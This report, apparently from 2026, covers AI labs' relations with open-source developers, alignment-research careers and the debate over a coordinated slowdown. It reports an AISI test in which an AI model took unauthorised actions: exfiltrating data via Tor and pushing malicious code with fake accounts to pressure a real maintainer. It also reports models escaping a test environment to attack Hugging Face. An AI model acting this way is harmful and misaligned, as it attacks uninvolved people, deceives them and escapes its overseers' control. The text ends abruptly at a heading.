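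*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. No maintainer could read that much, but a proof checker, which is a comparatively small program, can confirm every step. A maintainer who thinks Anthropic uses safety as a sales pitch can therefore still accept the result. The maintainer does have to check that Claude proved the right statement, because a flawless proof about the wrong program is useless. Few other kinds of safety work require outsiders to place so little trust in a frontier lab.

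The project shows that Anthropic kept helping open-source software after it refused to sign the letter. Anthropic had already reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source libraries (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). But Anthropic needed nobody's consent to write the proofs, because open-source licences let anyone study the code. Maintainers cooperate only when they answer a report, accept a fix or start using a proof in their own testing.

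### A malicious contribution to a real project

A safety test in July went wrong and affected at least one maintainer. AISI was testing how well several models could hack, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that on July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed 122 attempts at one exercise and found that in 10 of them, models had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

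In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). When the maintainer objected with a warning, the model replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and acknowledged that its own choices in the test setup had partly made it possible.

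### Did cooperation fall?

The known cases suggest that cooperation continued. Anthropic released code and proofs for open-source projects, developers kept publishing open-weight models, and a prominent open-model researcher taught safety students. None of these people or organisations is known to have withdrawn from joint work because of the letter. There is too little evidence to say that cooperation grew. Volunteers may also have helped less without this showing up in a handful of prominent cases, because they seldom announce it when they decide not to help.

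Most of the documented help also went from Anthropic to open source. Distrust would do more damage to cooperation from outsiders, who would be less willing to improve a lab's safety tools or accept its fixes. The table lists data that could show this effect.

| What to measure | What a fall in cooperation would look like |
|---|---|
| Monthly contributors to Petri who do not work for a frontier lab or safety organisation | Fewer after July 24, with no similar fall at comparable tools |
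| Fixes from Anthropic that maintainers accept, and how quickly | Fewer or slower than for equally good fixes from other companies |
| Open-model developers who let outside alignment researchers test a model before release | Fewer agreements after July than before |
| Alignment papers that use recent open-weight models | A smaller share, even though new models remain available |

Open-source projects usually keep public records of who changed the code and which fixes the maintainers accepted, so researchers could collect much of this without any company's permission. They would need to judge the quality of contributions as well as count them, because AI tools make it easy to submit code in bulk. A maintainer might receive more fixes in October than in June but get less useful help.

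OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. If the dispute itself damaged cooperation, outsiders should have pulled back more from Anthropic's projects than from the other two companies'. A similar drop in outside participation at all three would suggest another cause, such as a general loss of trust in frontier labs after the summer's hacking incidents.

AISI's disclosure came 11 days after the letter, so their effects are hard to separate. But they would likely make maintainers suspicious of different people. Anger about open weights would lead a maintainer to treat a fix from Anthropic more harshly, even when Anthropic's staff submitted it under their own names. Fear of fake accounts would make maintainers warier mainly of unknown newcomers, including genuine volunteers who had never worked for an AI company.

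## Who joins alignment research, who stays away and who leaves

People who decide against a career in alignment research seldom announce it. Resignations are much easier to see. In autumn 2026, several researchers left frontier labs over safety and explained why to large audiences. Earlier that year, one alignment fellowship turned away about 2,000 applicants.

### The size of the field

By one 2025 estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's estimates for 2022. BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses on AI safety, gives a looser figure of "a few thousand people" working to make AI go well.

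An estimate based on organisations and their staff can easily miss academics who publish on safety but don't belong to a safety group. Conference papers suggest there are many of them. A team that tracks safety research had an AI model read the title and abstract of every paper from three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 0.3% of the 2019 papers as AI safety, compared with 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, when one of the three conferences had yet to take place. The team also looked for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve.

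Most of the growth therefore seems to come from researchers outside the established safety organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that academics shun the subject. Philanthropy probably explains little of it, since only about 5% of the papers credit Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently named philanthropic funder. But researchers can write a safety paper without joining the field. The largest categories were interpretability and alignment training, and someone might study either to make a chatbot more useful, without worrying about misaligned AI.

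### Fellowships, courses and grants

The best-documented way into the field is MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes selection for the summer 2026 cohort. An AI screen removed about a tenth of the 2,203 applicants, and scores for research and technical skill removed 60% of the rest. Mentors then ranked 189 people, and 126 received offers.

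The table compares this with MATS's self-reported placement record, the reach of BlueDot Impact's courses, and the first round of the UK AI Security Institute's grant fund, which is open to universities.

| Route | Applicants or participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applicants | 126 offers (5.7%) |
| MATS alumni | 527 by 2026 | 75% of those from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency or security |
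| BlueDot Impact courses | More than 10,000 alumni | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| The Alignment Project (AISI) | More than 800 applications | 60 funded projects |

BlueDot Impact's placement rate of a quarter would put 2,500 of its 10,000 alumni in "impactful roles", more than twice the estimated number of full-time safety workers in 2025. Either those roles include many jobs that the estimate left out, or the rate does not hold for all the alumni. The courses take only 25 to 40 hours, so some graduates may already have been heading for such jobs.

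MATS received more applications in 2026 than ever before, but interest may not have grown. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, including a few duplicates, and 1,454 for summer 2025. MATS changed its application procedure between the two, so the counts may not be comparable. In 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage and about 7% of those who finished every stage. If the 1,454 were those who finished every stage, about 2,400 people entered the first, slightly more than the 2,210 in 2026.

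The same data do not show whether academics are staying away. The reported share of applicants with doctoral-level education fell from 28% to 8% between the last two cohorts, but the education figures for the latest cohort add up to only 75%. If everyone in the missing quarter had a doctoral education, the share would have risen to 33%.

These applicants also made their decisions before the disputes of summer 2026. MATS (2026) dates its analysis to May 10, and the deadline for the autumn fellowship was June 7, two days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with its hidden limit. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17 and will be better evidence of whether the disputes put people off.

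### A shortage of talent with 2,000 people turned away

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to publish their survey answers. The organisers reported broad agreement among attendees that talent, not funding, was the main constraint on AI safety. They based this on memos attendees had written for the event, not on a survey question, so there is no figure for how many of the 59 agreed.

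When the survey asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents. Many of these leaders may therefore have wanted more campaigners and policy experts rather than more alignment researchers.

One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as what safety leaders think. The critic guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guests were selected for their concern about existential risk, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, compared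 with 5% among the machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in the AI Impacts survey.

The criticism matters more for the forecasts than for the claim about talent, because people who run organisations know whether they can fill their vacancies. It still matters somewhat for the claim about talent, since leaders who look for recruits who share their outlook will find fewer.

MATS turns away 94% of its applicants, but the field could still have a shortage of talent if it mainly lacks experienced people. One survey respondent said that recruiting people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors, and that most fellowships act as "internship programmes for the labs". MATS also accepted only 27% of those who offered to mentor its winter 2026 programme, so a lack of willing mentors doesn't explain the rejections.

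If distrust of the labs halved applications to MATS, the programme could still fill its 126 places, so the effect of distrust is hard to see in the number of fellows. The fellows might be less able, but past cohorts give little sign that a smaller pool does much harm. Between summer 2024 and winter 2026, applications ranged from 878 to 1,454, while mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Distrust among senior engineers and academics could do more damage, because the field has fewer people to take their place.

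### Reasons for joining and reasons for staying away

The MATS fellowship is attractive even to someone with no strong opinion of alignment research. According to MATS, next summer's fellows will receive $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing power for about three months' work, with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and independent groups. An applicant may want to prevent a catastrophe, publish a paper or get a job at a frontier lab. MATS publishes no breakdown of why people apply, and there is no record of the people who never do.

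MATS reports that, in a survey of former fellows, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These answers suggest what alumni valued afterwards, which may differ from their reasons for joining. The 123 respondents also chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were probably more engaged and successful than most.

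Some people stay away from alignment research because they doubt the danger. Someone who expects normal AI development to solve the alignment problem, as some of Vael Gates's interviewees did, has little reason to make a career of it. Others, like the academics Naomi Saphra described, dislike the field's culture. Neither group would necessarily change its mind if Anthropic and OpenAI became more trustworthy.

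Employers and fellowships also keep out people who want to join. At MATS, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did, but they only modestly predicted how mentors later rated fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted selection but not mentors' ratings. An able software developer with no contacts in the field could therefore be at a disadvantage. If rejected, that developer would be missing from a count of people working in alignment, as would a developer who distrusts the field and never applied.

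Critics who suspect regulatory capture and researchers who quit a lab over safety both distrust the labs, but for nearly opposite reasons. The critics think the companies exaggerate the danger, whereas most of those who resigned think the danger is real and the companies take too little care over it. A researcher who resigned for that reason may well want to keep working on alignment somewhere else, but a developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may never consider the field, and nobody would notice that they had stayed away.

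### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and not on alignment, so his departure did not reduce the number of people working on alignment. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (AFP, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

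Coxon also wrote that the fear of extinction inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing more to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes him a more credible witness than a company spokesperson, and his account is good evidence against the idea that lab researchers only pretend to be afraid, though their employers could still use a sincere fear for commercial ends.

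Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

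Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon quit. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He doubted that governments would restrain the companies while nobody outside them could see what their most advanced systems were doing.

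On October 3, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued that the company had "thrived by trial and error", and that this approach was becoming too dangerous as AI grew more capable. He recommended that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson called his former colleagues clever and hard-working, and later told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

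OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the kind of failure Robinson described, but not his complaint that the company rushes from one launch to the next.

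Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who have left OpenAI, including Miles Brundage in 2024 and Josh Achiam in July 2026, five months after the company disbanded the Mission Alignment team he had led. Heidecke, another safety leader, left that same month, and Mia Glaese took over the safety teams. When a company replaces a departing leader, the resignation is weak evidence of how many people still do the work.

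### Staying at a lab or leaving it

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to work at frontier labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 saying they wanted to put safety first, and prominent people in the safety community encouraged engineers to join them. Critics in that community reply that the founders had already sped up the AI race by training GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Several future Anthropic employees helped develop it as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

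On October 8, Yoshua Bengio sided with those who want safety researchers to leave. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he told researchers at the labs that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He thought it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He criticised the chief executives for warning of catastrophe while continuing to build, and rejected the argument that each company must build the technology before a less responsible rival does.

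Bengio was also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that LawZero and similar groups still lacked time and people. His interest in hiring is a reason to read the letter carefully, but it also suggests that people who leave a lab can keep working in the field.

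He conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. Benton described another reason, colleagues' fear that less conscientious people would take their jobs. In a remark to Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon gave a less flattering explanation, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work safe.

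Coxon's appeal was milder than Bengio's. In the passage Fortune (2026) quotes, he asked lab researchers whether they should stay quiet or "call for different conditions". Employees can do the latter without quitting, and more than 1,100 did so in July by signing an open letter on pacing AI development.

The best recent example in favor of those who stay is from the week Robinson resigned, when OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody had to design and run those tests and report the failure. Transformer, which published Bengio's letter, argued that the decision looked right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. An outside regulator would still need people who can test such a model, and many of those people now work at the labs.

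The argument about replacement is stronger for junior than for senior staff. MATS rejects many applicants, so a lab could probably soon find another junior researcher, though perhaps a less experienced one. If experienced people are as scarce as the summit's attendees thought, a lab would struggle to replace someone like Hubinger. His departure would harm the lab's safety work more than a junior researcher's would, but managers would also take a threat from him to leave more seriously.

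The strength of the opposing argument, that safety staff lend credibility to the race, depends on the audience. The labs' safety teams may reassure politicians, customers and young researchers, but they plainly did not reassure the r/LocalLLaMA members who called safety a front for regulatory capture. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence also shows that an insider can make a company look less safe, at least if the company tolerates such candour.

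### Moving between employers and leaving the field

The table shows where five people went after leaving a frontier lab. The earlier cases come largely from Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

| Person | Work before leaving | Next step | Change in the number of alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024 | Co-led a team on aligning superhuman AI at OpenAI | Anthropic | None |
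| John Schulman, 2024 | Led alignment at OpenAI | Anthropic, then the startup Thinking Machines | None at first, then possibly one fewer |
| Lilian Weng, 2024 | Led safety at OpenAI | Thinking Machines | Possibly one fewer |
| Joe Benton, 2026 | Safety research at Anthropic | METR | None, if his assessment work counts |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Pretraining at Anthropic | Left the industry | None |

The five are well known and don't represent everyone who leaves, but they show why counting resignations is a poor way to measure the damage. Three of them left OpenAI, and at least two of those three joined a rival lab with its own safety programme.

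Suppose the field has 600 technical researchers, 200 of them at frontier labs. Over a year, 30 leave the labs because they distrust their employers. Of these, 24 join nonprofits, universities or government institutes, and six give up safety work. The labs have lost 15% of their safety staff, and the field has lost 1%. If the labs then hire 30 newcomers, they are back to 200 and the field has grown to 624. The totals would then show no sign of the distrust, although the resignation letters alone could suggest that the field was collapsing. Neither source would count the academics who might have joined if they had trusted the labs more.

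A move between employers can still change what research gets done. A researcher who goes from Anthropic to METR loses everyday access to unreleased models, unless Anthropic grants it, but gains the freedom to publish criticism. The move helps with some work, such as independent audits, but may be a serious loss for work that requires changing how a frontier model is trained.

Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years to tell whether they are leaving alignment research or only changing employers. MATS already knows who its 527 alumni are, but its survey cannot yet separate lab jobs from other safety jobs. In its results table, every respondent from one recent cohort is listed at a frontier lab and 94% of the same group at AI safety organisations, so either the categories overlap or the answers were miscoded. MATS could ask all alumni each year for their employer,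 their main task and their reason for any move. If people were only changing employers, the share at frontier labs would fall while the share working on alignment stayed the same.

MATS also has records of which mentors applicants chose in the last stage of selection, before anyone asked for their reasons. Some mentors work at frontier labs and others work for independent groups. If the events of summer 2026 made applicants distrust the labs, lab mentors should attract a smaller share of choices for 2027 than for 2026, after allowing for which mentors are on offer. A fall in total applications would suggest that people were avoiding the field itself, unless comparable programmes in other areas of machine learning saw the same fall.

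Neither source covers people who have never thought of applying, but an experiment with job advertisements could reach some of them. A recruiter could show software developers and academics the same alignment job at the same salary, changing only whether the employer is a frontier lab, a university or a government institute. People who would apply to the university but not to the lab distrust the employer. Those who turn down all three have some other objection. The recruiter could then show them an equally well-paid job in another area of machine learning to find out whether they object to alignment or to changing jobs at all.

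## The 2026 call to slow AI development and its political support

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. Within two months, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had publicly agreed that development needed to slow, and some of their customers had sued them over it. Earlier accusations of regulatory capture had mostly concerned rules that small companies might struggle to follow, but now the largest companies were openly discussing limits on competition among themselves.

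### The employees' letter

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

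The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, and so did Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on the morning of July 30, and Willison quoted 1,324 on August 2. About 86% of the people counted by August 2 had therefore signed before the letter was public, which suggests that the organisers found most of their support through contacts inside the companies.

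The employees asked the government for help because a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the reason no single company could risk slowing down. A lab would also need a way to check that its rivals had slowed down, since it would be unlikely to trust their word.

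The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs, including some who don't work on safety, were worried about automated AI research. It provides little evidence about technical communities outside the labs, because only employees of frontier companies could sign. Independent developers who read it learned that this worry was widespread among the companies' technical staff, but also that their chief executives and chief scientists had signed the same request.

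### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

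His argument depends on alignment research. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models far better subjects and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Readers who consider alignment research a sales tool would see no benefit in waiting for more of it.

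He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
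- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### The November proposals

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Lotz (2026) covered that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their offices. The law would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help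 build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic would wait 14 days and had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much the wait slows a lab depends heavily on its length. Suppose a lab produces a new model every six months and can do no work on the next one until the wait ends. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of models it builds by about 7%, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by about a third. The true effect would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with older models during the wait. But Anthropic's voluntary version would clearly slow the company much less than the law it recommended.

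### Why critics saw a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually so they can charge more. The leading labs spend heavily on each new model because a rival may release a better one, and their customers benefit from that competition. If all the labs slow down together, each can sell its existing models for longer without losing customers to the others. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure them, but a cartel also protects its members from losing customers to each other.

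The labs would also gain influence over newcomers. If the companies agree on safety standards and Congress later turns them into law, future competitors will have to follow rules that the incumbents chose. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece published before the September essay, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drug makers cannot enter the market. It objects in particular to giving the government power to block models that fail safety tests, which could be hardest on open-weight developers.

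In August, David Sacks had objected more broadly that a new regulator, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. In a post quoted by Kahn, he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". This is a serious argument even for someone who accepts the danger, because when only a few people control an AI system, they can misuse it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he also called the November plan "regulatory capture".

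Investors' reaction gave critics another argument. Anthropic's recently listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh. If shareholders had expected the plan to hurt the company, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, since the shares had dropped the week before and investors may have been responding to something else.

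Smaller companies and independent developers seem to have complained more about rules than about a pact to slow AI development. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance. On forums, some anonymous programmers read Amodei's support for mandatory testing as an attempt to outlaw his competitors, especially open-source ones. The most detailed accusation that the labs had formed a cartel came from paying customers and their lawyers.

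### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and so broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement.

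They had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Their lawyers relied on what executives had said in public:

- On September 12, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
- Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting.
- The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

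The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. This reasoning is awkward because it makes a company that asks for permission look guiltier than one that stays silent about the law. Still, the three statements together suggest that the four executives did more than share an opinion. The legal question is whether they agreed to slow down or only to talk about safety, and Lehane's statement does not settle it.

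The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The companies could reply that sharing test results is very different from refusing to compete on price, but an agreed limit on how fast models improve would be harder to defend.

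Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies control its safety through private agreements. He shared Amodei's fear but drew the opposite conclusion about who should be in charge. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs object to the companies acting without an antitrust exemption, but not to their asking Congress for regulation or even for such an exemption.

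The case was at an early stage on October 3, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. No judge had yet allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

### Do the labs need a waiver?

The idea of a waiver was older than the September essay. Anthropic had raised the antitrust problem well before the summer's incidents gave it a stronger reason to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from the company for regulators to explain what safety cooperation the antitrust laws already allow. Earlier in 2026, senators also tried to write a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

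The scope of the request is disputed. Amodei called for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. Labs could use it to warn one another about a dangerous flaw. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. That could include agreeing on when to release their next models.

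Some specialists doubt that the labs need an antitrust exemption to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes give the labs more room to cooperate than the debate implies. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but still propose a way for the labs to hold safety talks.

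A joint pause is harder to accommodate. Lawfare quotes one market leader as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Such a promise makes sense for safety, because a lab loses less by stopping when its rivals stop too. Cartels depend on the same kind of promise, with each member holding back as long as the others do. Because a safety agreement and a cartel can take the same form, a regulator would have to look at what the agreement covers. A pact that covered dangerous training methods but left prices and ordinary products to competition would be much easier to defend.

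### Would the rules bind the companies that proposed them?

A slowdown would restrict the companies asking for it, as the labs' defenders point out. But every cartel restricts its own members, and these companies would still benefit if they gained more from their rivals' restraint than they lost from their own.

Amodei argues that the rules he favours help challengers. In an August post that The Code reproduced, he wrote that Anthropic had asked for tougher tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. Suppose Anthropic leads a smaller lab by six months, and a 90-day wait applies only to frontier models. If the wait delays Anthropic's next model by the full 90 days, Anthropic's lead shrinks to about three months. But the smaller lab also has to wait once it reaches the frontier. The rule would make it easier to catch up with the leaders but harder to overtake them, so both sides are partly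 right.

Amodei's position on liability and state law is stronger evidence against the capture charge. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and wrote that following the rules should not protect companies from liability. Both would be expensive for a company as large as Anthropic. A company seeking to shield itself would probably ask instead for one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects compliant companies from lawsuits.

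Anthropic also gives something up by taking these voluntary steps, though how much is unclear. A six-week delay could let a competitor release a better model first. Waiting two weeks before using a new model to work on the next one is a small sacrifice by comparison, and Anthropic can drop either commitment if its rivals refuse to follow. Its use of outside evaluators may be a more telling concession, because they could reveal things that embarrass the company.

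### Critics who reject both plans

Several critics of the labs want AI regulated but think the proposals are too weak. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the employees' request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Amodei's defence is that a leading company can set an example that forces competitors to behave better, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so in his view, getting competitors to copy them would not justify speeding up the race. He also opposes a broad federal ban on state rules for frontier AI.

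The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, disagrees with Amodei about how much time alignment research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. The country would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

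The AI researcher David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune in July that it would be "insane" to hand control of AI development to systems that are not clearly aligned. Critics like him distrust the labs but believe the danger is real. They want an authority that can say no to Anthropic, which is one reason a poll that found distrust of AI companies would not be evidence of opposition to safety laws. But these critics write about AI risk for a living, so their views are weak evidence of what ordinary software developers think.

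### What the public thought

In October, about a month after Amodei's first essay, the AP-NORC Center published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a report on the views of American adults. The center is a research organisation run by a news agency and the University of Chicago's survey institute, and its finding shows that there was an audience for a slowdown.

People can hold that opinion without supporting a particular plan. They might think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or chatbots for children, and have no view on whether developers should wait 90 days before using a model to help build another. Others may want slower progress but distrust a slowdown run by the companies themselves.

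Polls from before the letter cannot show how people reacted to it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, a month before it. If a pollster repeated the same question in October with a sample of that size, a change in support of less than about four percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Comparing the institute's poll with AP-NORC's would be even less reliable, because AP-NORC surveyed adults in general rather than likely voters.

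It is also unclear how the accusation of regulatory capture would affect public opinion. Amodei told his critics in August that people's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". A voter who thinks AI companies are greedy might reject any rule that Anthropic supports, or might want a much stricter one. The accusation could lower support for the companies' own plan while raising support for regulating them.

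### The midterm elections

The November elections provide some evidence that supporting AI safety did not hurt candidates. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Transformer, which depends on AI safety funding, had some reason to welcome this result.

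However, it also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group could do well just by backing Democrats. If Democrats won 70% of close races, a group that supported them in 20 of those races could expect about 14 victories without persuading anyone. Analysts would need to compare each group's results with forecasts made before it spent its money.

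The capture charge was unlikely to decide many votes in any case. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

### Where the charge carried weight

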